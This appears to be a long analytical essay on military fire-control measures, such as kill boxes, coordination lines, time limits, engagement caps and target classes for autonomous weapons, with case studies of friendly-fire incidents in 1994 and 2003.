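Forces may not fire into a no-fire area unless the headquarters approves each mission, or they are using the minimum force needed to defend a friendly unit against an enemy attacking from inside the area. The ban covers the effects of fire, so a shell that lands outside the area breaches it if fragments fly in. Effects also count for a restrictive fire line, which commanders draw between two friendly forces moving towards each other.

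The coordinated fire line applies only to surface weapons. A battery can fire beyond it without asking the commander responsible for the ground, but must still clear the airspace its shells will fly through. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2025) explains that planners put the line as close to the leading troops as they can.

Armies and air forces have argued most about the fire support coordination line. The Field Artillery Association's *Counterfire at the Corps and Division* describes it as permissive for the air component beyond the line and for the land component short of it. Land commanders must coordinate with the commanders affected before firing beyond the line, and the air commander must coordinate with the land commander before firing short of it.

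Each side therefore cares where the line runs. Suppose a land force's guns reach 30 km and its commander draws the line at 80 km. In the 50 km between, the guns cannot reach the enemy and aircraft cannot attack without asking. Marine planners, whose artillery often cannot reach the line, call such a strip a sanctuary for the enemy. They draw a battlefield coordination line closer in, beyond which Marine aircraft may attack without the ground commander's approval. Kill boxes can also open the strip to aircraft one piece at a time. But a line drawn too close hampers a fast advance, because the land force soon needs to fire beyond it and must coordinate each time.

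The argument about distance is also about command. In the late 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Fire Drill*, the Air Force formally objected to draft doctrine that would have given the ground commander control of all fire in an area reaching well beyond the line. The 2019 doctrine is a compromise. The land commander sets priorities and timing out to the force's boundary, which may be far beyond the line. An air commander in charge of interdiction across the theatre may still attack inside that boundary after coordinating, and the joint force commander settles disputes.

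### What an open box leaves in force

Opening a kill box removes coordination steps but not the duties to identify the target, obey the rules of engagement and limit harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that designating a kill box "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area", and that fire there should comply with the rules of engagement and the law of war. They repeat the warning for free-fire areas and coordinated fire lines.

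In the formula for the envelope, a kill box helps to define P, the permitted places, and T, the permitted times. Its only limit on C, the class of target, is that targets must be on the surface. It does not change I, the identification criteria, so a lorry's presence in 449LG35 is not enough to identify it as an enemy lorry. A hospital there keeps its legal protection even if nobody has drawn a no-fire area round it, but a no-fire area makes a pilot more likely to know about the hospital.

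Interdiction crews who need no further clearance must still follow the theatre's target identification standards. They must also obey the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Staffs assess this with a set method when they plan an attack.

One criticism is that the name and the practice still encourage crews to treat everyone inside a box as a target. The military's own reviews after the 2003 invasion included discussion that "kill box" was "too barbaric" and that the Defense Department should find another term, but the working groups kept it.

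The name "kill box" was probably least misleading in 2003, when it was used for every square in the theatre, including those where pilots went to refuel, and so implied little about the people below. The reviewers then recommended that controllers not send aircraft to a kill box "unless they are supposed to kill something". This made orders clearer, but it also led crews to expect targets in any box they enter.

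How kill boxes are used is a more serious concern than what they are called. A kill box removes the call to the land headquarters before an attack. That call is meant mainly to protect friendly troops and avoid wasted attacks, but the officer who answers may also know that refugees are using the road. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that in some fast-moving missions a single aircrew could carry out every step from finding the target to authorising the attack. The crew still has the same duty to identify the target, but fewer people can notice a mistake.

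Defenders can answer that the coordination has taken place by the time a box opens, and that planners can exclude protected places. This answer is good for fixed sites such as bridges and hospitals but weaker for refugees, who may reach the road an hour after the box opens. Neither Neuenswander and colleagues nor Fillman and DeFore compare how often crews misidentify targets inside and outside kill boxes, so the size of the effect is unknown. A commander worried about misidentification can open a single keypad instead of a whole cell, and for one hour instead of twelve.

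## Limits on time and on the number of engagements

A kill box or an engagement zone needs a start time and an end time as well as a boundary. These times make up T in the formula for the envelope, and most of them come from the airspace control order. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the order normally covers the same 24-hour period as the air tasking order. The land, sea and air headquarters collect their units' requests for airspace, resolve conflicts among them and send them to the airspace control authority by a deadline. The authority merges the requests and should issue the order early enough for staffs to extract the parts their units need.

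### How a measure starts and stops

NATO treats a measure as valid either for the order's period or for a stated time. The time field on NATO's form is optional, and a measure without its own end time presumably lapses with the order. The American request form has a field for "valid/void times", normally given in Zulu time (Coordinated Universal Time) so that headquarters in different time zones use the same clock.

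Headquarters can also activate a measure on call. Planners publish the shape of a transit corridor or restricted zone in the airspace control plan, and later only an announcement is needed to activate it. Temporary minimum-risk routes, which lead aircraft to the troops they support, can come into use before the paperwork is complete. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that the airspace control order may not show the dimensions of these routes, so an air defence crew relying only on the order might not know about one.

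A measure that expires by default needs no message to end it. NATO's "time slot", for example, restricts some activities in a volume of airspace for a set period to give other users more freedom, and the restriction ends automatically when the period does. Cancelling a measure early requires a message that reaches every affected unit. The Air Force publishes changes to the order either as needed or at set intervals. NATO's request form includes a reference number for sending critical new measures during the day over Link 16, a military data link. When a land commander moves the fire support coordination line, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require notice to all affected forces and enough time for them to adjust.

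The rules for identifying targets can change on a different schedule from the airspace measures. They may appear in the special instructions, which come in baseline, weekly and daily versions, so a crew could be using last week's definition of "hostile" with today's airspace measures.

As with kill boxes, missing the end of any permission is more dangerous than missing its start. For a restriction, missing the start is more dangerous.

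| Change the unit misses | What the unit does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A permission opens | Keeps asking before it fires | Delay or a lost target |
| A permission closes early | Keeps firing without asking | Fire on friendly forces that have moved in |
| A restriction starts | Fires as before | Fire on whatever the restriction protects |
| A restriction ends early | Holds fire or keeps asking | Delay or a lost target |
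| A restriction gets a later end time | Treats it as expired | Fire on people who are still inside |

Expiry by default is therefore a good rule for permissions but a risky one for protections. If a no-fire area lapses while a delayed patrol is still inside it, the patrol loses its protection even if every unit reads the order correctly. Planners can reduce this risk by making protections last longer than the permissions around them, or by keeping them in force until someone cancels them.

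Whoever sets an end time also has to specify whether it applies to launch or to impact. The difference hardly matters for a shell that lands within a minute or two. But a loitering munition launched at 14:50 into a kill box that closes at 15:00 could still be searching for a target at 15:40, after friendly troops have entered. Only a limit on the time of impact would protect them.

### How quickly a sighting goes stale

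In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

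The answer depends partly on how far the tanks could have gone. If a target moves at speed v for time t after the last sighting, it must be inside a circle of radius vt, whose area is

A = π(vt)²

The scenario does not give a speed, so the table assumes 30 km/h. It also assumes one unrelated armoured vehicle, such as a friendly vehicle or an ambulance on a tracked chassis, for every 50 square kilometres of countryside.

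| Age of sighting | Radius | Area | Unrelated vehicles in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 79 km² | 1 or 2 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | 6 |
| 40 minutes | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 25 |
| 60 minutes | 30 km | 2,830 km² | 57 |

Doubling the age of the sighting quadruples the area the tanks could be in. After 20 minutes that area is more than four times the size of a GARS keypad near Baghdad, and after an hour it is larger than a whole GARS cell. The area keeps growing while the swarm searches, at about 31 square kilometres a minute by the 20-minute mark, so drones that can search only 10 square kilometres a minute cannot keep up.

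The same calculation gives a time limit for the grant. If the commander lets the swarm search up to a distance R from the sighting, the sighting stays valid for a time R/v. For R = 5 km and tanks at 30 km/h, that is 10 minutes. For R = 10 km, it is two hours for someone walking at 5 km/h and 40 seconds for a jet at 900 km/h. A new sighting restarts the time limit, and a reconnaissance drone that keeps the tanks in view stops the circle from growing.

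The circle is the largest area the tanks could have reached at the assumed speed. Rivers and woods block some routes, and tanks that went to find cover may have stopped after a kilometre. On a good road, though, they might drive at 60 km/h, which would make the area four times as large. A commander who knows the ground can justify a smaller area than the formula gives, but should have to state the reason.

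Time and place limits therefore have to be set together, as they are in rules for autonomous weapons such as the US directive and a draft treaty. Suppose the swarm may search only within 5 km of the sighting. That protects everyone outside the boundary, but after 10 minutes the whole formation may have left, and any armoured vehicle still inside may belong to someone else. Just Security says that hunting for the scattered tanks, even inside the assigned area, would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original target group. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

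The calculation also covers only the target's position. A bridge doesn't move, but a bus can drive onto it a minute after the last photograph, and a tank crew can surrender without moving. A grant based on a sighting should therefore last no longer than R/v, and there may be good reasons to make it shorter.

### Mines and the law on weapons left to act alone

A mine explodes when a ship, vehicle or person sets it off, usually with nobody there to decide. States agreed time limits for such weapons more than a century ago. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), signed at The Hague, came into force in January 1910. According to the text published by the US State Department, its first article requires:

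- an unanchored contact mine to become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it;
- an anchored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring; and
- a torpedo to become harmless when it has missed its mark.

The one-hour rule limits place as well as time. A drifting mine has no fixed position, but in a current of 4 km/h it can travel only about 4 km in that hour. An anchored mine stays where it was laid, so the convention sets no fixed time limit on it until its mooring breaks. The warring states promised only to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time".

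The convention has large gaps. It does not cover modern influence mines, which can detect a ship without touching it. States without suitable mines had only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules apply only if every state in the war has joined. The legal study *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, but that it still shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that become binding through states' practice.

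*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets both time limits and maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work as a mine 120 days after being laid.

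Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to destroy themselves in the first 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If the full 1,000 fail, the back-up has to disable at least 99% of them. Neither mechanism needs a message to work, so a lost radio link cannot extend a mine's life. The protocol also prohibits self-deactivating mines with anti-handling devices that can still work after the mine itself has stopped working. These devices set off a mine when someone tampers with it.

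Supervision can replace the self-destruction timer on anti-personnel mines laid by hand. These mines need no timer inside a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor, if the soldiers clear the mines before leaving or hand the area to another state's forces that accept the same duties. Outside such areas, hand-laid mines must generally meet the same figures as scattered ones. One exception covers mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, which soldiers may use without a marked and fenced area for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them stays close by and keeps civilians out.

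Supervision can fail when the fighting goes badly, whereas a timer would keep running regardless of who held the ground. If an enemy attack drives the soldiers away, the protocol releases them from the duties to monitor and clear the minefield until they regain control. Meanwhile, the enemy's forces must maintain the protection as far as they can.

The rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines are looser. The protocol requires these mines to have self-destruction or self-neutralisation, and a back-up, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no limit in days. "Active life" was one of the most controversial issues in 2006 talks on such mines, according to a negotiating paper from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. States could also delay meeting the anti-personnel figures for up to nine years for mines they already had.

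Many states later decided that a timer was not enough. A 30-day timer shortens the danger, but it does not protect a child who steps on the mine on the second day. According to GICHD's *International humanitarian law*, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention prohibits anti-personnel mines entirely.

### Limits on the number of engagements

A time limit does not restrict how much a weapon can do before the limit expires. Amended Protocol II, for example, requires armies to record how many mines they scatter but sets no maximum. A commander can also limit the number of engagements, N, in several ways. Magazine depth limits a unit to the missiles or rounds it can fire before reloading. A salvo limit restricts how many it may fire at one target or at one time. A renewal cap stops the unit after a set number of engagements until a person extends the grant.

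Magazine size, salvo limits and renewal caps restrict different things. If a launcher holds 16 missiles and the crew fires two at each target, the crew can make eight engagements. A salvo limit of two missiles per target doesn't reduce that number. Only a renewal cap, which requires new authorization after a set number of engagements, makes someone reconsider before the launcher is empty.

Limits on the amount of fire can also serve purposes other than preventing mistakes. The U.S. Army's *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* lists "avoid target overkill" among its principles of fire control, and explains that these principles are meant to help the platoon find, shoot and hit the enemy first, not to restrict subordinates.

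The strictest limit allows only one engagement before authority must be renewed. A missile battery under centralised control already works this way, since its crew must ask permission to engage each track. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, reportedly does too. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to engage each target it finds.

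A cap is useful mainly because it does not depend on the other limits being right. If h is the greatest harm that one engagement can cause, total harm H cannot exceed

H ≤ N × h

A cap of N engagements still applies if a planner has drawn the boundary around the wrong valley, set the end time a day late or written identification criteria that fit friendly aircraft. The unit might then attack the wrong targets, but it must stop after N engagements.

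A cap on engagements helps most when one mistake affects many targets. Suppose 12 friendly aircraft are returning to base, and a battery has a 1 in 100 chance of mistaking each of them for an enemy. If the errors are independent, the expected number of mistakes is 0.12, and a cap of two would hardly ever matter. But if all 12 aircraft are using the wrong transponder code, they may all look hostile. Without a cap, the battery could fire at every one. A cap of two would protect at least ten of them until someone had checked the results of the first two engagements.

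Whether a renewable cap on engagements limits harm depends on what the person renewing it learns first. If an officer approves another two engagements as soon as the battery asks, before anyone has checked the wreckage or heard from any missing pilots, the cap only briefly delays further engagements. After k renewals, the bound on harm becomes (k + 1) × N × h, where N is the number of engagements allowed per grant and h is the most harm one engagement can cause. An order can prevent uninformed renewals by requiring a report on the earlier engagements before each one.

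Caps on the number of attacks are harder to apply to a swarm. Suppose the brigade allows ten attacks, and its drones split into five groups that lose contact with one another. If each group counts only its own attacks, the swarm could make 50. The operator therefore has to divide the ten attacks among the groups before launch, two to each. One group might then find six tanks and be able to attack only two, while another finds none and leaves its two attacks unused.

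A cap on the number of engagements also does little to limit harm when a single engagement can be catastrophic. One missile can destroy an airliner with 300 people on board, so even a cap of one allows 300 deaths. The cap has to be combined with limits on the target and the weapon.

The main objection to caps is that an enemy can use them up. A battery with a cap of four, facing 20 cruise missiles, would have to stop with 16 still coming and ask for more authority. That request could take too long, since the whole engagement at Al Udeid was expected to last about two minutes. An attacker who knew the cap could use it up by sending four cheap drones ahead of the missiles. Commanders can reduce the problem by setting a separate cap for each class of target, with a high one for ballistic missiles, which are hard to confuse with airliners, and a low one for aircraft. But the battery must then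 classify each track correctly, or it will count an aircraft against the wrong cap.

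## Limits on the class of target

A commander can also limit fire authority by kind of target, C in the formula for the envelope. For example, a battery may be allowed to engage missiles but not crewed aircraft, and a drone may be allowed to attack only radars. Someone has to define each class, and a person or a machine then has to decide whether a particular object belongs to it.

### Who writes the class and who applies it

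| Class | Who writes it | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a force declared hostile | The few officials who may make the declaration | The soldier or aircrew facing the target |
| Missiles, but not crewed aircraft | The air defence commander who delegates engagement authority | The battery's crew and its radar software |
| Radars of listed types | The operator, through a library of radar signatures | The munition's sensor |
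| Materiel, but not people | Defence department policy | Weapon designers and reviewers, then the weapon and its supervisor |

A force declared hostile can be the broadest of these classes. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, it may be a civilian, paramilitary or military force, or a group of terrorists. An appendix to the standing rules, which the handbook does not reprint, restricts who may make the declaration. After the declaration, membership in the force is enough to make someone a target. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) quotes an example in which an unarmed enemy soldier sees an American and only stares. The example's answer is to shoot, because the soldier belongs to a hostile force. The American still has to judge whether the person is an enemy soldier.

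NATO staffs normally examine planned targets one at a time. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how they locate and describe each target, check the intelligence, confirm that it is a lawful military objective and put it on a prioritised list. The crew must then positively identify it before attacking. Granting authority to fire on a class of targets eliminates most of this work for individual targets. If a machine decides whether a target belongs to the class, a match with the stored description serves as both validation and approval.

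Sari argues that an operator who knows only the class of target at launch cannot complete the verification the law requires at that point. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and that duty applies to the actual person or object they attack.

The class "materiel, but not people" comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on weapons that select targets without an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this requirement if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against materiel targets. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, explains that "materiel" means equipment, and includes aircraft and vehicles among his examples. Both usually have people inside,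 so a weapon limited to materiel targets may still kill people. The directive requires the senior review for autonomous weapons that aim at people, while some proposed rules would forbid them.

### The class and the sensor's test

Commanders usually think of a class in terms of allegiance and purpose, such as "enemy bombers attacking the port", but sensors measure speed, altitude, heading, emissions, transponder replies and shape. Someone therefore has to translate the class into a target profile, a set of measurable features that stands in for the class but never matches it exactly.

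| What the commander means | What a sensor can test | What may pass by mistake | What may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy bombers | No transponder reply, high speed, heading towards the base | A friendly jet with a broken transponder | A bomber following a friendly route |
| Enemy air defence radars | Frequency and pulse pattern | A decoy transmitter | A radar that is switched off |
| Enemy tanks | Shape and heat | A friendly tank of the same model | A tank under a net |

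Many tests produce a score instead of a yes or no. Gubrud (2015) describes an anti-ship missile approaching an unknown vessel. Its computers compare radar and infrared signals with a database and calculate how well they match. Designers can set a high threshold for attack, but if they required certainty, the missile would never hit anything. With a lower threshold, the missile attacks more enemy ships but also more cruise liners.

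### The Harpy

The Harpy, the Israeli company IAI's drone for destroying air defence radars, has one of the narrower target tests among weapons in service. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous", and IAI advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. In Sari's account, the crew sends it into an area chosen in advance, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation.

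A radar signature is a good feature to test, because lorries and ambulances do not transmit like air defence radars. But a match identifies only the kind of transmitter. A radar produces the same match on an empty hill, on a hospital roof or beside a column of refugees. If two armies use the same model, the signature may not show which army a radar belongs to.

The operator can reduce these risks by choosing an area without hospitals or neutral forces. The limit on place then gives protection that the limit on class cannot, although it does not account for refugees who arrive after launch. The radar's own crew may also be nearby. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* describes how the Harop, a related IAI drone, would destroy a radar and any operators near it. Those operators are probably soldiers and lawful targets, but an attack limited to a class of equipment can still kill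 people.

Other loitering munitions now have wider classes of target. Of the 24 for which the International Committee of the Red Cross published figures (ICRC, 2023), 14 have target profiles for people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. The Russian Lancet-3 can attack various types of object, some of which are not military by nature. Such a class is much harder to translate into a test, because an air defence radar is military almost wherever it stands, whereas a lorry may be a military target one day and carry civilian goods the next while looking the same.

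### How broad a "specific target group" may be

American policy also uses the breadth of the class to decide which weapons need senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it is exempt from the review if it has no autonomous mode. The Department of Defense used the phrase "specific target groups" in its 2012 directive without defining it. Scharre, who led the group that drafted that directive, writes that the phrase caused considerable confusion. The 2023 version added a definition, which he considers its most significant clarification.

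The definition is "a discrete group of potential targets". The official examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels. A general class or a specific type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify.

Under this definition, the Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon, as Just Security notes, because "enemy radars" is a general class. If a crew launched it only at three radars the crew had already located in one air defence battery, those radars would look much more like a specific target group, though the munition would still need review because it has an autonomous mode. The sensor would apply the same test in both cases, because it can recognise a type of radar but not the particular radars the crew chose.

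A group of targets is therefore particular mostly because of where and when it is found. The directive accepts this for homing missiles that find their target after launch, and relies on tactics and procedures to maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. CNAS (2021) describes a similar arrangement for some two-stage weapons. An operator selects a concentrated group of targets, a carrier releases smaller munitions over it, and each munition selects its own target within the group.

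The dispute is over how broadly a target group can be defined. Gubrud asked in 2015 whether an operator could specify a group by type, location, allegiance or behaviour. He pointed to the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which could search for an enemy fleet and pick out one ship while out of contact with any person. The Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous. Gubrud wrote that if human nomination of the target were the only criterion, even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous. He proposed that autonomous weapons never be allowed to seek generic classes of target, which would rule out the Harpy's normal use.

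The 2023 definition partly answers his question, because type alone is no longer enough. But it sets no maximum number of targets or distance between them, and it does not settle when targets stop counting as a group, which is the difficulty with the scattered tank formation. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to explain how closely connected the targets in a group must be.

A single maximum size would be hard to justify. A flotilla in an empty stretch of ocean may be easy to distinguish from everything else even if its ships are kilometres apart, while five tanks in a village may be hard to distinguish if both armies use the same model. It would make more sense to require the commander to name an area and a period in which nothing else is likely to fit the target profile.

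The directive's wording may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

### When a good test picks the wrong targets

Even an accurate test can produce many mistakes if members of the class are rare. Suppose a radar shows 5 hostile and 200 friendly tracks. The test catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of friendly ones, and the battery engages every track that the test flags. The expected numbers are:

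- hostile tracks engaged: 5 × 0.99 = 4.95
- friendly tracks engaged: 200 × 0.01 = 2

That makes about 7 engagements, 2 of them against friendly tracks. The test correctly identifies 99% of friendly tracks and 99% of hostile ones, but 29% of its "hostile" results are wrong because friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones by 40 to 1.

With a stricter threshold, the battery would engage fewer friends but miss more enemies. If the test caught only 90% of hostile tracks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of friendly ones, the battery would engage an average of 4.5 enemies and 0.2 friends per raid. It would also let through an average of 0.5 enemies per raid, up from 0.05. A commander facing cruise missiles aimed at a crowded port might not accept that increase.

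Limiting where the battery may fire can improve the figures without changing the test. Suppose it may fire only inside a zone that all 5 hostile aircraft must enter, and published routes keep 180 of the 200 friendly aircraft out. The second row of the table shows the result if the other 20 friendly aircraft are no more likely to look hostile than the 180 kept out.

| Limit on place | Hostile tracks engaged | Friendly tracks engaged | Share of engagements on friends |
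|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.95 | 2 | 29% |
| Keeps out 180 friends; errors unrelated to place | 4.95 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Keeps out 180 friends; all the errors are inside the zone | 4.95 | 2 | 29% |
| Keeps out 90% of friends and 90% of enemies | 0.5 | 0.2 | 29% |

In the third row, the errors are correlated with place. Suppose the friendly aircraft most likely to look hostile are damaged ones, flying off their routes with failed transponders and heading for the base that the zone protects. The damage that makes them fail the test also brings them into the zone. The 180 aircraft outside were unlikely to be misidentified anyway, so excluding them prevents no mistakes. The error rate among the 20 inside is 10% instead of 1%.

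In the last row, the limit reduces the number of friendly aircraft engaged only because the battery engages fewer aircraft of every kind. A boundary makes each engagement more reliable only if it excludes a larger share of friendly aircraft than of enemy aircraft.

Errors can also be correlated, as when a whole squadron uses the wrong transponder code. The boundary then does not protect the friendly aircraft inside the zone, though a cap on engagements would protect most of them.

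Software that chooses targets for many weapons could make such shared errors more common. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon extended to programs that direct groups of drones, because these programs increasingly make the decision to strike. If one program classifies targets for 100 drones, a mistake in its target profile affects all of them.

### Whether class is the weakest limit

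Critics can argue that class is a weaker limit than place or time because the opponent controls much of the evidence about a target's class but cannot change the time or move a line on the battery's map. An enemy pilot can appear friendly by flying a return route meant for friendly aircraft, and a cheap drone can carry reflectors that make it look like a bomber. A radar crew can set up a decoy transmitter for a Harpy to attack, or switch off the real radar.

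The American directive lists decoys, spoofing and jamming among the causes of a weapon's "failure", and requires tests against adversaries who adapt. An approved autonomous weapon may also need a new review if its intended targets or the expected countermeasures change substantially. A target profile can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the weapon, whereas a boundary's coordinates stay the same.

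The contrast with limits on place is not absolute, since an enemy who jams satellite navigation can make a drone misjudge which side of a boundary it is on. Avoiding a test can also hamper the enemy. A radar that stays off to escape a Harpy cannot guide missiles, so the attacker achieves much of what it wanted without destroying anything. Copying a civilian or friendly signature may hamper the enemy far less.

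Some classes of target are hard to imitate, and this is the best reply to the critics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a ballistic missile as one that does not rely on aerodynamic surfaces for lift and follows a ballistic trajectory once its thrust ends. That definition is close to a test a sensor could apply. An airliner cannot fly such a path, and an enemy who wants to imitate a ballistic missile has to launch something that does. Firing at the imitation wastes an interceptor but does not shoot down a friendly aircraft. If the test wrongly flagged one friendly aircraft in 100,000, a battery with 200 of them on its screen in each raid would average one mistake every 500 raids.

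Allegiance has no physical signature like a ballistic missile's, so "enemy aircraft" will remain a much less reliable class than "ballistic missile", however good the radar. A commander can reasonably let a battery fire at ballistic missiles based on that classification alone, but should want other evidence before it fires at aircraft.

The reply is weaker for missiles in general. The Joint Chiefs of Staff group aerodynamic missiles, which use wings or fins for lift, with aircraft as air threats. Some of these missiles fly at the speeds and heights of a jet, so a grant that covers "missiles but not crewed aircraft" depends on a distinction that radar software can get wrong. In 2003, for example, a Patriot system classified a British jet as an anti-radar missile.

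## Friendly fire while control measures were in force

The British jet, a Tornado, was lost in one of five incidents between 1994 and 2026 in which armed forces fired on their own side or an ally while control measures were in force. Military investigators examined four of these incidents at length. The sources for the fifth, over Kuwait in March 2026, are brief official statements and press reports.

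A limit can fail because it sets the wrong place, time or class of target. It can also fail because the people relying on it understand it differently, as happened in the earliest of the five cases.

### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, 1994

In 1991 the United States and its allies began Operation Provide Comfort to protect Kurds in northern Iraq. They banned Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. American fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, while US Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials and supplies inside it. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar plane were supposed to keep track of both.

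GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes the rules for crews. Each day, fighters were supposed to search the zone with radar before any other aircraft entered it. Crews who intercepted an unidentified aircraft had to report it to the airborne command element, an officer on the AWACS who could stop an engagement.

The rule that fighters entered the zone first protected slower aircraft from any Iraqi fighter waiting there. It also helped the fighter pilots identify other aircraft, because if everyone obeyed it, no aircraft already in the zone could be friendly.

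But the helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that officials let them enter before the fighters, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Nobody told the fighter pilots, and by April 1994 the people involved had at least five different understandings of the arrangement.

| Who | What they believed |
|---|---|
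| Black Hawk crews | The fighters-first rule did not apply to them |
| F-15 fighter pilots | No friendly helicopters were in the zone |
| The AWACS controller handling the helicopters | They would stay close to the zone's edge |
| The airborne command element | Helicopter flights were not an integral part of the air operation |
| The task force commander | Every fighter squadron received the helicopters' schedule |

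The commander believed this because he flew with an F-16 squadron whose leader had made a special effort to get the schedule, as F-16s sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15 squadron had not done the same. The daily air tasking order listed the helicopter flights "as required", without times.

On 14 April two Black Hawks stopped at Zakhu and then set off for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The crews told the AWACS where they were going, but the controller did not recognise the code name for Irbil or look it up. Two F-15s entered the zone about an hour after the helicopters first did. Mountains then hid the helicopters from the AWACS radar, and the symbol that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the controllers' screens.

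The lead F-15 pilot detected slow, low-flying aircraft and reported them twice. The first time, a controller replied that the AWACS had no radar contact there. The second time, a controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly. The pilot interrogated the helicopters' transponders and got a friendly reply for about a second, then nothing. Yet the AWACS had begun receiving friendly replies from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown, and the replies were continuous for two of those minutes.

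Each F-15 pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and decided they were Hinds, a Russian-made type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two" and later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile, and all 26 people aboard the helicopters died.

Andrus (1994), in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board President's Opinion*, blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from headquarters and ended with the misidentification. He found "general misunderstanding" about how far the airspace control order applied to the helicopters, and concluded that the lead pilot had acted within the rules of engagement.

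GAO accepted the chain of events but disagreed with parts of the account. Andrus had written that the F-15s received no reply in one transponder mode because the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone. GAO found that the F-15 pilots should have received a reply with the settings they described, whatever code the helicopters were using. It also noted that the pilots had not reported the intercept to the airborne command element, although the airspace control order required them to.

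This omission supports a different explanation, that the limits were good enough and the pilots ignored them. Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots in the operation had discipline problems and an intense rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The mission director said the F-15s had time to fly back to Turkish airspace, refuel and still catch the helicopters before they left the zone.

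A report to the officer on the AWACS would have gained time but might not have saved the helicopters. He already knew about the intercept and testified that he had not intervened because he had no idea the pilots would fire so quickly. GAO thought it difficult to predict whether direct contact would have changed the outcome.

The helicopters were well inside the airspace that the F-15s were there to police, so the limit on place did not fail. The pilots misjudged the class of target, after a rule about the order of entry had led them to believe that no friendly helicopter could be there. Pilots who had never heard of that rule might have taken a second look. A rule with an exception that only some people know about is therefore worse than no rule, because the others treat the rule as evidence of what is there.

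Within a day, commanders began to correct this by adding helicopter flight times to the air tasking order and tightening the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters. They also had radios fitted to the Black Hawks so that the crews could talk to fighter pilots, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades.

### Marines north of a bridge, 2003

At Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq, the pilots and their controller agreed on a limit that was in the wrong place. According to Marine Corps University's *An-Nasiriyah*, a force of 5,800 Marines and sailors began fighting for the city on 23 March 2003, the fourth day of the American-led invasion. Charlie Company of the 1st Battalion, 2nd Marines, took a bridge on the city's northern edge, came under heavy artillery, rocket and small-arms fire, and asked for air support.

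Charlie Company had no air controller, so one with Bravo Company, southeast of the bridge, handled the request. The Southeast Missourian's *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* reports that he cleared two A-10 attack aircraft to fire on vehicles north of the bridge, not realising that they were Charlie Company's. Under this blanket clearance, the pilots made several attacks before someone told them to stop.

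The number of Marines the aircraft killed is uncertain because Iraqi forces were also firing at them. The battle killed 18 Marines and wounded 17 in the area, according to the NZ Herald. Officials told CBS News that the air attack had killed as many as 10 (*Friendly Fire Marred Iraq 'Battle'*).

US Central Command's investigators blamed poor communications and a battle plan that changed during the fighting. They found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). They were more critical of the controller, who could not see the area. His immediate commander had cleared him to call in aircraft, but they said he should have consulted the battalion commander, who would have known that American troops were there.

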